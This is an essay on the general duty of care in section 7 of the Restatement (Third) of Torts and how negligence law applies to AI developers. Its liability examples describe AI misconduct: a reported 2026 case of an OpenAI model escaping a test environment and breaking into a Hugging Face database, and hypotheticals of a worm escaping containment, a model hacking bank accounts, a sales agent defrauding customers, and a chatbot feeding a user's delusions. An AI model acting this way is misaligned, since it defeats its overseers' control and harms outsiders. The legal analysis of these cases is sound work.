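# The general duty of care in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, applied to AI developers

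## What the Restatement is and what section 7 says

Section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* is a rule of American negligence law under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes other people reasonable care. The American Law Institute, a private association of judges, practicing lawyers and law professors, adopted the volume in 2010. The section does not mention artificial intelligence, but its wording is general, and a 2024 primer from the research organization RAND and later scholarship argue that a duty of this kind already binds AI developers without any new statute.

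### The Institute and its Restatements

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have been wronged sue the wrongdoer for compensation. Most of it is common law, which judges have built up case by case. In the United States, those are mainly state judges, so the rules can differ among the fifty states. Negligence, the tort at issue in section 7, covers harm caused by carelessness.

Since the 1920s the American Law Institute has tried to bring order to the case law by drafting Restatements, which are numbered rules that look like a statute, with comments, illustrations and notes on the cases. No legislature enacts them. Courts may find a Restatement persuasive, but it becomes law in a state only when that state's courts adopt it, and they tend to do so one section at a time. The Institute's *New Jersey and Idaho Supreme Courts Adopt Restatement Sections* (2026) records two recent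 cases, one on lawyers' duties to people who are not their clients and one on restrictions on selling land. Utah adopted section 10 of the torts volume, on the negligence of children, in a babysitter's suit over an eye injury, according to the Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017), but that decision did not settle whether Utah follows section 7.

Lawyers continue to disagree about whether the Institute describes the law or tries to improve it. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023), a survey of how state courts have received the new approach to duty, quotes a 2017 footnote by Kentucky's high court. The court observed that many lawyers think the torts Restatement has given up description "for a role as advocate," and added that nobody should read its own citations to the Restatement as an endorsement unless it said so. That complaint is fair when applied to section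 7, since most state courts did not decide questions of duty this way in 2010 and still do not.

### A trampoline in the road

The Iowa Supreme Court case *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) illustrates the rule. In the late summer of 2006, James Kaczinski and Michelle Lockwood took apart a trampoline and left the pieces in their yard, about thirty-eight feet from a gravel road, without tying them down. A few weeks later, a thunderstorm blew the top onto the road. Charles Thompson swerved to avoid it and rolled his car into the ditch. He and his wife sued.

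To win, they had to establish five things.

| Element | The question about the trampoline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the owners have to take any care at all for people on the road? | Judge |
| Breach | Did they fail to take reasonable care when they left the pieces loose? | Jury |
| Factual cause | Would Thompson have crashed anyway if they had tied the pieces down? | Jury |
| Scope of liability | Was a crash among the dangers that made leaving them loose careless? | Jury |
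| Harm | Did Thompson suffer injury or damage to his property? | Jury |

A judge may take a jury question away only when no reasonable person could answer it differently.

Scope of liability, the least intuitive of the five, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Lawyers traditionally call it proximate cause, but the drafters dropped that term because jurors took it to mean the cause nearest in time or place. In their example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable, because handing her the gun was careless only in that she might shoot someone. Likewise, if the trampoline's owners were careless only in ignoring the wind, a visitor who stubbed a toe on the frame as it lay in the yard could not recover on that ground.

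### The wording of section 7

Under subsection (a), people must ordinarily take reasonable care whenever something they do "creates a risk of physical harm." In most injury cases, therefore, a court can go straight to the other elements without discussing duty.

Under subsection (b), a court may decide in exceptional cases that a defendant has no duty, or a modified one, if "an articulated countervailing principle or policy" justifies "denying or limiting liability in a particular class of cases." The judge must state the reason openly, and the exemption must cover a category of defendants or claims. A judge could in principle exempt everyone who owns land beside a road, but could not exempt Kaczinski and Lockwood alone because their bad luck was so unusual.

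Soon after the trampoline case, the Iowa Supreme Court made an exemption to the general duty of care. It held that a company hiring an independent contractor owes no duty to members of the contractor's employees' households, because the contractor controls the work site and its work is often too specialized for the hiring company to supervise.

Section 4 defines physical harm as impairment of the human body, including illness and death, or damage to land or tangible property. Thompson's injuries and his wrecked car both qualify. If his second congregation had lost a morning's collection because he never arrived, that would be pure economic loss, and the church could not recover it under section 7.

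The word "creates" also limits section 7. Under section 37, someone whose conduct did not create the risk owes no duty of care unless one of the affirmative duties in sections 38 to 44 applies. Those duties arise from such things as a statute, a promise to help, or a special relationship like that of a school with its pupils or a business with its customers. A neighbor who saw the trampoline top on the road and did nothing would owe Thompson no duty. The owners cannot avoid a duty by arguing that they merely failed to tie the pieces down, because the drafters look at the whole course of conduct, and the owners put the pieces there.

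Courts sometimes find that a defendant created no risk. A dissenting justice of the Iowa Supreme Court (2013) described an earlier decision, *McCormick*, in which an electrical subcontractor had finished its job before another company's worker was electrocuted. There was no evidence that the electrical work was defective, so the subcontractor had not created a risk and section 7(a) did not apply. States can also adopt section 7 without section 37. Nebraska had adopted section 7 several years before Stenzel (2015), in *To Create a Duty or Not to Create a Duty*, urged it to add section 37.

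### Moving foreseeability out of duty

The idea of a general duty is fairly recent. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts casebook, mentions an English opinion of 1883 as one supposed origin and describes the older common law as virtually the opposite. The classic American dispute is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) recounts that Justice Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because she stood outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Justice Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to everyone and that foreseeability should come in later, as a limit on how far liability extends.

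Most American courts followed Cardozo and made foreseeability part of duty, so judges decided it. Iowa's courts used to weigh foreseeability, the relationship between the parties, and public policy when deciding whether a duty existed. The trampoline's owners won in the trial court under this approach. The judge thought nobody would have foreseen the top reaching the road, concluded that there was no duty, and dismissed the case without a trial. An intermediate appeals court agreed.

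Section 7 moves foreseeability from the duty question to breach and scope of liability, and the Iowa Supreme Court followed that approach. The only duty question left was whether some principle or policy exempts property owners as a class from taking care to keep obstructions off the road. The court found none, noted that the public has a strong interest in clear roads, and sent the case back for trial.

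Under section 7, a judge can no longer end a case by ruling that there was no duty because the harm was unforeseeable on the particular facts, but can still rule that there was no breach if no reasonable person could find the harm foreseeable. That test is harder for a defendant to meet, and the ruling settles only the case at hand.

The Nebraska Supreme Court's decision in *A.W. v. Lancaster County School District 0001* (2010) illustrates both halves. A stranger walked past a school office without signing in, two teachers questioned him and then lost track of him, and he sexually assaulted a five-year-old in a restroom. The trial court dismissed the suit because it found the assault unforeseeable. The Supreme Court agreed that police reports of crime in the neighborhood could not have put the school on notice. But it thought reasonable people could differ about what the staff should have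 expected once the man was inside, so it sent that part to trial. The court adopted section 7 in the same opinion, but said that the outcome would have been the same under the old approach and that section 7 rearranged the questions in a negligence case more than it changed them.

Their reasons were much the same as Iowa's. What someone should have foreseen depends on the details of each case, and judging it takes common sense and no legal training, which is why the law gives such questions to juries. Duty rules are meant to guide the conduct of whole groups of people in advance, and a finding about one afternoon in one school cannot do that. The Nebraska Supreme Court also admitted that its earlier reasoning had been circular, because it had found an attack on a university campus foreseeable and concluded from this that the university had a duty to guard against foreseeable attacks.

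Trial judges elsewhere have had trouble applying the older approach. In a Texas robbery case that Steenson describes, the judge held a two-day hearing with rival experts just to decide whether a duty existed, which is close to trying the case. A Tennessee appeals judge said it was "almost impossible" to weigh foreseeability at that stage without doing the jury's work.

Critics object that judges lose a useful way to screen out cases. A defendant who wins on duty avoids trial, but one who has to argue about breach will often face a jury, and that prospect is a reason to settle even a weak claim. A Kentucky appeals judge complained that the new approach lets jurors make law under the name of fact-finding.

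I would not dismiss this, but the record in the states gives it less support than one might expect.

Indiana courts still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. In 2016, the state's high court held that a shooting inside a neighborhood bar is unforeseeable as a matter of law, which at least set a clear rule for a whole category of cases. But in 2020, the same court decided whether a bar owed a duty over a parking-lot fight based on whether the staff had reason to expect trouble that night. A dissenting justice objected that the jury should decide that question.

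Courts in states that follow section 7, such as Iowa, can still stop a case early by limiting the duty of care, if they justify the limit as a policy for a class of defendants. In 2021 Iowa's high court considered a case in which a strip club's guard had asked a drunk customer to leave. The customer refused a cab, and more than thirty minutes later a car killed him half a mile away. The court held that the club's duty had ended when he left, because a wider duty would expose Iowa businesses to potentially limitless liability.

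### How the states have received it

The Arizona Supreme Court has accepted only part of the scheme. In *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007), it cited a draft of section 7 and removed foreseeability from the duty analysis. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), it rejected the default duty. Ernest Quiroz had died of mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, and his family blamed dust that his father had carried home on work clothes decades earlier. The majority held that a duty in Arizona must come from a recognized special relationship or from public policy, which judges should look for mainly in statutes. It also held that the claimant must prove the duty exists.

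The majority mainly objected that section 7 amounts to a duty that everyone owes to everyone all the time. It reasoned that, under the family's theory, the employer would have owed a duty of care to the father's babysitters and cab drivers and to the children's playmates. It also thought the line between sections 7 and 37 was illusory, because almost any failure to protect someone can be described as creating a risk.

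Two dissenting justices replied that owing a duty does not by itself make someone liable, and that a person who swings a golf club on a sidewalk plainly owes care to passersby. The majority agreed about the golfer but traced the duty to sources such as the criminal statutes on assault. That looks strained, because people expected each other to be careful with heavy objects long before there were criminal codes to consult. It is also hard to see what statute would cover an untied trampoline, though older Arizona cases do protect travelers on the highway.

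*Quiroz* also shows that removing foreseeability from the duty analysis does not always help injured people. The family could not rely on older Arizona decisions that had based a duty on foreseeable harm, because those decisions were no longer good law after *Gipson*, and the court did not replace them with a default duty.

Counts of the states that follow the Restatement therefore need care. Steenson lists Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska as having adopted its position on foreseeability and duty, but Arizona has adopted only the part on foreseeability. California and Wisconsin already had a general duty, although California's judges still weigh foreseeability when they consider an exception. Courts in Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have declined to adopt the Restatement's approach. Delaware's judges called it "too wide a leap," fearing that it would make tavern owners liable for drunk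 customers when the legislature had chosen not to. Steenson correctly answers that section 7 lets courts keep such a limit. The Kansas case concerned trees at a rural crossroads, and the court expressly did not decide whether to drop foreseeability.

In the most recent count, from April 2026, Abungu finds that the vast majority of state courts still treat foreseeability as relevant to duty, and that little has changed since a 2011 survey of every jurisdiction. Abungu and Steenson disagree about Kentucky. Abungu lists it among the states that have dropped foreseeability from duty, based on a 2013 decision, but Steenson reads that decision as seemingly limited to open and obvious dangers on land.

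## How to decide whether an AI developer owes a duty of care

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, argues from existing tort law that AI developers owe a duty of care by default, because everyone has a general duty not to harm people or their property through carelessness. The primer's summary does not cite section 7.

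An AI developer can owe a duty of care even where section 7 does not apply. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a duty to everyone whom a company's activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty is closer to Cardozo's formula in *Palsgraf* than to the Restatement's, and it would bind most developers in states that never adopted section 7.

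Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, co-wrote both of these works. He also wrote the fullest academic treatment so far, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists him as a reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on the subject. His view is influential, but the three works should not count as three independent opinions.

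According to the RAND report, much of the law here is uncertain. States may disagree on important points, the choice of which state's law applies depends partly on where the harm happened, and foreseeability is a "pliable concept." The greatest uncertainty in the report concerns harm that other people do with a developer's model. A lawyer therefore has four things to check: whether the developer's own conduct created the risk, whether the harm is physical, whether the state considers foreseeability when deciding if a duty exists, and whether a court would exempt developers as a class.

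### Did the developer create the risk?

A developer can put people at risk long before it sells anything and long after it gives a model away. The table is based on Ramakrishnan's account of how companies build and release models. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Stage | How people could come to harm | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
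| Training and testing | The model, or something it wrote, gets out of the test environment | Limit what it can reach, or stop the test |
| Storing the weights | An employee or outside attacker steals them | Little, once the thief has a copy |
| Internal use | Staff give the model real work and it does damage outside the company | Monitor it, restrict it or shut it down |
| Closed release, through a website or programming interface | Users get dangerous help or bad advice | Watch for misuse, check identities, cut users off, retrain the model |
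| Open release of the weights | Anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards | Almost nothing |

Some companies give a powerful model to selected users first. Anthropic did this with one model so that organizations running critical infrastructure could get it before the public.

van der Merwe and colleagues give a hypothetical case of careless testing. Researchers who want to know what a new model can do ask it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, gets out, and eventually damages property on millions of machines. There is no customer in this story and no criminal. The company built the model, asked for the worm and ran the test, so its conduct plainly created the risk.

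Something similar happened two years later, in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and broke into an online database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ramakrishnan describes it as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a leading AI company and causing trouble outside. In the hypothetical the researchers asked for the dangerous program, whereas the real model carried out the intrusion on its own. That difference could matter a great deal to a jury deciding whether OpenAI had been careful enough, but it should not affect whether OpenAI owed a duty, since OpenAI chose to train the model and to run it where it did.

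A developer whose model weights are stolen might argue that the thief created the danger and that the developer merely failed to prevent the theft. The trampoline's owners could have made a similar argument about the wind. Courts that follow the Restatement look at the whole course of conduct, which here includes making the model and keeping its weights where a thief could reach them.

A developer that openly releases a model able to help with a cyberattack leaves a hazard in place and cannot recall the weights. This weakens the separate argument that the developer's part ended when it posted them. That argument worked for the subcontractor in Iowa's *McCormick* case, but only because nobody had shown that the subcontractor left defective work behind.

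A developer can best argue that it created no risk when its model contributed nothing to the danger. Suppose a user types out a plan to attack a coworker and the chatbot neither helps nor encourages him. The danger existed before he opened the program, so the developer would owe the coworker nothing unless one of the Restatement's affirmative duties applied. The answer changes if the chatbot reinforced the user's delusions, as in a case Ramakrishnan discusses in which a chatbot validates a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her.

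### Is the harm physical?

The general duty of care covers death and bodily injury, including a suicide that a chatbot encouraged. It mostly does not cover financial loss or emotional distress, although AI agents can cause a lot of both.

In Ramakrishnan's main example, a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds an innocent customer. The customer has lost only money, so under the ordinary rule she cannot recover from the developer in negligence unless they had a contract or some other special relationship. In the classic case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a careless audit, and Cardozo held that the lender could not recover from the accountants in negligence.

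Ramakrishnan compares the fraudulent agent to a famous stock trader's parrot that escapes and squawks about the markets. Somebody follows its tips and loses money. Nobody thinks the trader should pay, but most people would want the agent's developer to pay. Negligence law nevertheless treats the two cases alike.

This is a problem for another of the hypotheticals that Ramakrishnan and his co-authors published in 2024, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law, but the account holders' loss looks purely economic. Ramakrishnan acknowledges in his later article that this might complicate a claim for money stolen from a bank. The worm is a safer example because it damages machines.

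Intrusions into databases fall between the two. If a model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, the company may still spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan writes that tort law offers no remedy for that spending, citing a 2003 California decision about unwanted emails sent through Intel's computers. A company in Hugging Face's position could use section 7 only for damage the intrusion did to tangible property. Whether erased data counts as such damage is unsettled, and courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes.

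Emotional distress gets a little more protection. A person can usually recover for distress after being placed in physical danger, or after watching a close relative die through someone's negligence. Undertakers also owe families a duty not to mishandle a body. But a New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed no duty to vegetarians who were distressed after eating its meat-filled food. Ramakrishnan concludes that, under existing authority, a child whom a chatbot draws into sexualized conversation has no negligence claim for the distress alone. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because Section 47 of the same Restatement allows recovery where negligence in certain kinds of activities or relationships is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. A court could include companion chatbots for children among them.

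Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did them. He rejects broader duties. A general duty to avoid causing distress would let people sue when a company retires a chatbot they have grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and one to avoid enabling fraud could expose a programmer to liability for teaching coding to a teenager who later became a swindler.

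In one of his weaker arguments for this duty, he suggests that developers who made voluntary safety commitments to governments should not now be able to deny the responsibility. But the 2023 White House commitments he cites were to test models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, not to ensure that a sales agent will not cheat customers. He also admits that a victim would find it hard to show that she relied on the commitments.

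His stronger argument is that the developer made the agent, along with any tendency it has to deceive. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's high court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a special risk. The dissent objected that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss. But if a bank can owe such a duty over someone it merely hired, it is hard to argue that a company owes none when it built an agent and saw it deceive people in testing.

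The proposed test would still be difficult to apply. Suppose the sales agent tells a customer that a one-year warranty lasts for five years. A human who said this knowing it was false would be committing deceit, but not one who had misremembered the warranty. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent able to pursue goals can have intentions in the sense the law requires. But deceit also depends on what the speaker believed, and language models often produce false statements with no sign of a plan to mislead.

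The test also leaves gaps. A customer-service agent that makes an unauthorized offer has committed no crime or intentional tort, so Ramakrishnan would borrow from contract law. For the harmless but expensive database intrusion, he would borrow from the federal computer-hacking statute. He accepts that each extension needs its own justification. As the law stands, the defrauded customer has no claim against the developer under section 7 and would need a court to go beyond it.

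### Does the state test foreseeability first?

In states that still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, someone with a physical injury can still lose at that stage. Abungu is mainly concerned with courts that judge foreseeability on the facts of the individual case, as New York's do. The 2011 survey he relies on found that most state courts consider whether the particular plaintiff's injury or risk was foreseeable.

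His example is a hospital that lets an autonomous agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an unusual interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data that nobody could have predicted. A judge who asks whether this particular failure was foreseeable might agree and dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

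Abungu proposes that the judge ask more broadly whether someone suffered personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's autonomous agent. If so, the harm would be foreseeable enough for a duty, and the developer could argue about the details later, under breach and scope of liability. He limits the proposal to personal injury and to agents that work with little or no human oversight.

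He defends it by arguing that developers choose to make their systems hard to predict. They could use simpler methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer accuracy and scale. They also choose to let a system find its own strategies by trial and error. He thinks they should not escape liability by citing unpredictability they created.

That argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. No decision tree can do what a modern language model does, so the choice was often whether to build or deploy the agent at all. Whether a hospital should have used such an agent to schedule heart surgery is worth asking, but that question concerns reasonable care rather than duty. The case for a duty is simpler, because anyone who builds software to schedule operations can foresee that a scheduling mistake might kill a patient.

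One objection to Abungu's categories is that they expose developers too widely. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover almost every way an agent could injure someone, so the test would screen out hardly any claims. Abungu replies that a duty is not a finding of liability, and that careful developers can still win on breach. That is right, but developers would still face pressure to settle, which the RAND paper also predicts.

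Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of duty because nobody takes extra precautions against a danger they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, that compensating injured people matters too, and that developers might choose more transparent designs as a result. The first answer is the strongest, because it means a developer would not have to pay for a harm no reasonable developer could have anticipated.

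In effect, his proposal would bring section 7's default duty into states that have not adopted it, but only for one kind of defendant. The better reason to accept it is that juries should judge the details, which is the reason the Iowa and Nebraska courts gave for applying the duty to all defendants. Abungu goes further in states that already follow the Restatement, where he would let judges deny a duty on policy grounds only in extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security. Section 7(b) is broader than that, and developers will certainly try to use it when a third party has done the harm.

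### Is there an exemption for misuse by others?

In the last of the 2024 hypotheticals, a company releases a powerful system without properly checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to build a worm that causes millions of dollars in property damage. He could not have done this without the system.

Under the Restatement, the company can still be liable when a criminal's act came between its conduct and the harm. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably gives someone else the chance to do wrong. Section 34 applies the usual test for scope of liability even where someone else's independent act also helped to cause the harm. Here the harm is within that scope because it resulted from the risk that made the company careless, which was that someone might use the system for a cyberattack.

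An AI developer would find it hard to argue that serious misuse is unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many AI experts warn about it and that developers themselves acknowledge the danger. However, the RAND paper notes that many of these harms are of a new kind and had not yet happened when it was written.

A judge may still rule that there is no duty. A comment to section 19 notes that a good deal of ordinary business creates opportunities for other people's misconduct. An eye-catching roadside display may distract drivers, and some people who buy cars or guns will misuse them. The drafters thought sending every such claim to a jury would be troublesome, and wanted judges to consider the policy implications first, when deciding whether a duty exists. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid licenses.

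In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty of care to people killed with handguns. The victims' relatives had argued that the manufacturers marketed and distributed their guns so carelessly that they fed an illegal market. The court was concerned about the enormous number of possible claimants and the long chain of dealers and buyers between a factory and a shooting. It also found no adequate evidence that the manufacturers could realistically have prevented the crimes, but left open the possibility of a duty in a future case with better evidence on that point.

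Ohio's high court disagreed the following year and let Cincinnati sue gun makers for negligence, because the city was complaining about the makers' own marketing and distribution. Congress stopped most such suits in 2005 by giving the industry broad immunity, with some exceptions.

How well *Hamilton* fits AI depends on how the developer released its model. A company that offers a model through its own website deals directly with anyone who misuses it. It can look for suspicious requests, demand identification and close accounts, so the court's doubts about remoteness and control apply much less. A company that has published its model's weights is more like the gun maker, because it does not know who has the model and cannot take it back.

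A court that followed *Hamilton* too closely would therefore protect the developers that keep the least control over their models. The court could avoid this perverse result by considering the developer's decision to release the model. A developer that posts a dangerous model has decided to supply everyone at once, whereas a gun maker sells through dealers who can turn a buyer away.

Some exemption from the duty of care is probably still justified. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes email so efficient that a criminal can send malware to far more people. He uses these cases to argue against strict liability, but he accepts that negligence law may also need a limited duty for misuse. He rejects a complete exemption, which he says some people in the industry seem to favor.

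Under section 7(b), courts could sensibly exempt developers from the duty when a criminal has exploited an ordinary, widely useful ability of the model, such as teaching or sending email. The duty would remain when the developer knew, or should have known, that the model gave people unusual help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This rule covers a class of cases, as the section requires, and a judge could apply it without deciding whether the safeguards were good enough.

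No state has to draw the line there, and the RAND report predicts that states will differ, as they have on guns. This is plausible, since most American courts say that a defendant is liable for carelessly enabling foreseeable misconduct, but in practice some require that the misconduct was especially easy to foresee. Because a worm can spread across state borders, a developer could owe a duty to victims in one state but not in another for a single careless release.

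## How to judge whether the developer took reasonable care

Section 3 of the Restatement gives three primary factors for deciding whether a developer breached its duty of care: how likely its conduct was to cause harm, how severe the harm could foreseeably be, and how burdensome precautions would have been.

### Weighing one precaution at a time

The three factors match a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose from its mooring while its attendant was away, struck another vessel and sank. Hand wrote that the owner's liability depended on whether the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

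B < P × L

The court found the owner negligent for leaving the barge unattended. According to Perry's *Harmful Precautions* (2023), a comment to section 3 describes the same comparison as a cost-benefit test, in which the benefit of a precaution is only the part of the risk it would remove.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing $4 billion in physical damage, an expected loss of $2 million. A safeguard that removes three quarters of that risk would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 million. If the safeguard would cost the developer $600,000, leaving it out is negligent.

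A second safeguard would cost $400,000 and save only $250,000 by removing half of the remaining risk, so the developer may leave it out. Together the two safeguards cost $1 million and save $1.75 million, so a claimant who presented them as a single package could wrongly make the second look necessary.

Suppose the first safeguard also blocks lawful uses of the model worth $1.2 million. Its burden rises to $1.8 million, more than the $1.5 million it saves, so by this comparison reasonable care no longer requires it.

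A court might not count all of that $1.2 million. Perry finds that most American courts consider only what a precaution would cost the defendant. They would count the developer's lost sales but not the users' own losses, so the answer changes only if more than $900,000 of the total falls on the developer. Perry thinks courts should also count a precaution's burden on other people. He gives the example of a bus driver taking medical staff to a hospital, where slowing down would protect pedestrians but delay treatment for patients. Under the usual approach, the driver can be negligent for not slowing down even if slowing down would do more harm than good.

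This is a difficulty for Ramakrishnan, who favors negligence partly because it accounts for AI's benefits to people other than the developer. In one of his examples, a company must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Refusing to answer does the company very little harm but may do a worried parent considerable harm. If courts ignored the harm to the parent, negligence law would push the company to refuse too often. Jurors may reach more sensible results than the formula would, since judges do not normally instruct them to use it. Under California's standard instruction, they simply decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

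The greater problem is that nobody knows the real probability. In the example, experts for the two sides could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

| Chance of the accident | Value of the safeguard | Negligent to omit it at a burden of $600,000? | At $1.8 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1.5 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $300,000 | No | No |

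The answer to whether the developer took reasonable care changes at a 1 in 5,000 chance of harm if the burden is the lower figure, and at about 1 in 1,667 if it is the higher one. A small revision of the original estimate would therefore decide the case.

Uncertainty about how much a precaution reduces risk matters less when the possible harm is enormous. In Ramakrishnan's hypothetical example, a developer could cause $200 billion in damage, and raising its safety spending from $50 million to $200 million would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%. That reduces expected damage by $800 million, and the extra $150 million would still be justified if the actual reduction were only a fifth of the estimate.

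Some dangers may have no known safeguard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, argues that negligence law cannot deal with these, because the claimant has no precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's high court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

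That answers Weil when the model is too dangerous to release at all. A model that is useful to millions of people is a harder case, because judges sometimes refuse to let a jury find a whole activity negligent. When a claimant argues that the defendant should have abandoned the activity, some courts also weigh the activity's value to society, which would help the developer.

### What other developers do

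When there are no reliable numbers, industry practice is often the most useful evidence. Under section 13, following a custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from one in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

Hand had explained why in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats without working radios missed weather reports that would have sent a careful captain into harbor, and they lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and available device.

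The RAND report predicts that courts will give industry practice a lot of weight. It advises developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to limit unsafe behavior, and monitor the use of models they host. It also recommends protecting the weights from theft, installing reasonably robust safeguards against misuse, and releasing models in ways that make those safeguards hard to remove. A developer that skips a common precaution should replace it with something comparably rigorous.

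This advice may go further than the law requires. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) argues that a reasonable developer must know the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. That rule is fair for a small company, but it protects a leading laboratory less, because section 12 of the Restatement takes a defendant's superior knowledge into account. If a company's own researchers have shown that a safeguard works, the company cannot plausibly defend its failure to use it by arguing that the rest of the industry does not use it yet.

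The RAND report also points out that careful developers can raise the standard for everyone by publicizing their methods, since a widely adopted precaution becomes a custom that courts can consider. Federal guidance has been less useful to juries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, Choi notes, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment." Almost any developer could therefore say it had met the standard.

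### Safety frameworks and the new statutes

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. If a developer promised a test and then skipped it, a claimant can usually tell the jury. Courts generally treat a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness, but they don't treat the rules as the legal standard, which would let a company protect itself by promising less.

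California has required the largest developers to have these documents since January 1, 2026, when SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, each of these developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company incorporates industry-consensus best practices, how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk. Catastrophic risks include an incident in which a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

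New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and reduced the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

A claimant might argue that a violation of these laws is more than evidence of negligence. Under Section 14 of the Restatement, a person is negligent if they break, without excuse, a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. One example is a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. In California, such a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

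Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for hacking ability, but the developer releases one untested, and the model breaks into a power company and damages its equipment. The developer has violated SB 53 by not complying with its own framework. The power company could reasonably argue that this violation shows a lack of reasonable care, because preventing catastrophic harm is one of the law's purposes. A court could answer that SB 53 is mainly about transparency and that the developer, not the legislature, chose the precaution. The law also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains. A claim based only on late publication of the framework would be much weaker, since the delay would rarely have caused the accident.

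Under section 16, complying with a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that the developer should have done more. This rule suits California's SB 53 (2025), because a developer can comply with a framework that requires very little of it. The legislature seems to have expected other law to supplement the statute, which contains a finding that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. An earlier California bill would have made reasonable care an explicit statutory duty, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

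### Should courts treat developers like doctors?

Courts instead judge doctors and lawyers by the accepted practices of their profession. A doctor who followed an accepted practice has taken enough care, even if most other doctors prefer another treatment. *The T.J. Hooper* does not apply to these professions, so a jury may not decide that the whole profession should do better.

Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers whether the professional standard should apply to AI developers. Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, would reserve that standard for occupations that meet three conditions. The work must depend on subjective judgment because the field is an inexact art, carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and serve a vital function in society. Choi doubted that AI work qualified, because society did not yet depend on it and developers' methods were similar enough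 that experts might agree on a common baseline. He suggested strict liability at first, then ordinary or professional care depending on whether experts came to agree on that baseline.

His essay on negligence, published the same year, is more favorable to the professional standard. He argues that practices are changing too fast, and vary too much between uses, for a single measure of reasonableness. Under the professional standard, experts would have to testify about what the industry does, which would make its practices public, and courts could still punish methods that no competent developer would defend.

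The ordinary standard is nevertheless the better choice for the largest developers. Medical custom comes from a large, licensed profession whose members owe loyalty to their patients. A handful of companies dominate the most advanced AI work, and they are competing to release models quickly. If all of them skipped an expensive test, skipping it would be the custom, and a stranger injured as a result would have no claim under the professional standard. Under the ordinary standard, the developer could tell the jury that its rivals skipped the test too, but the jury could reject that excuse.

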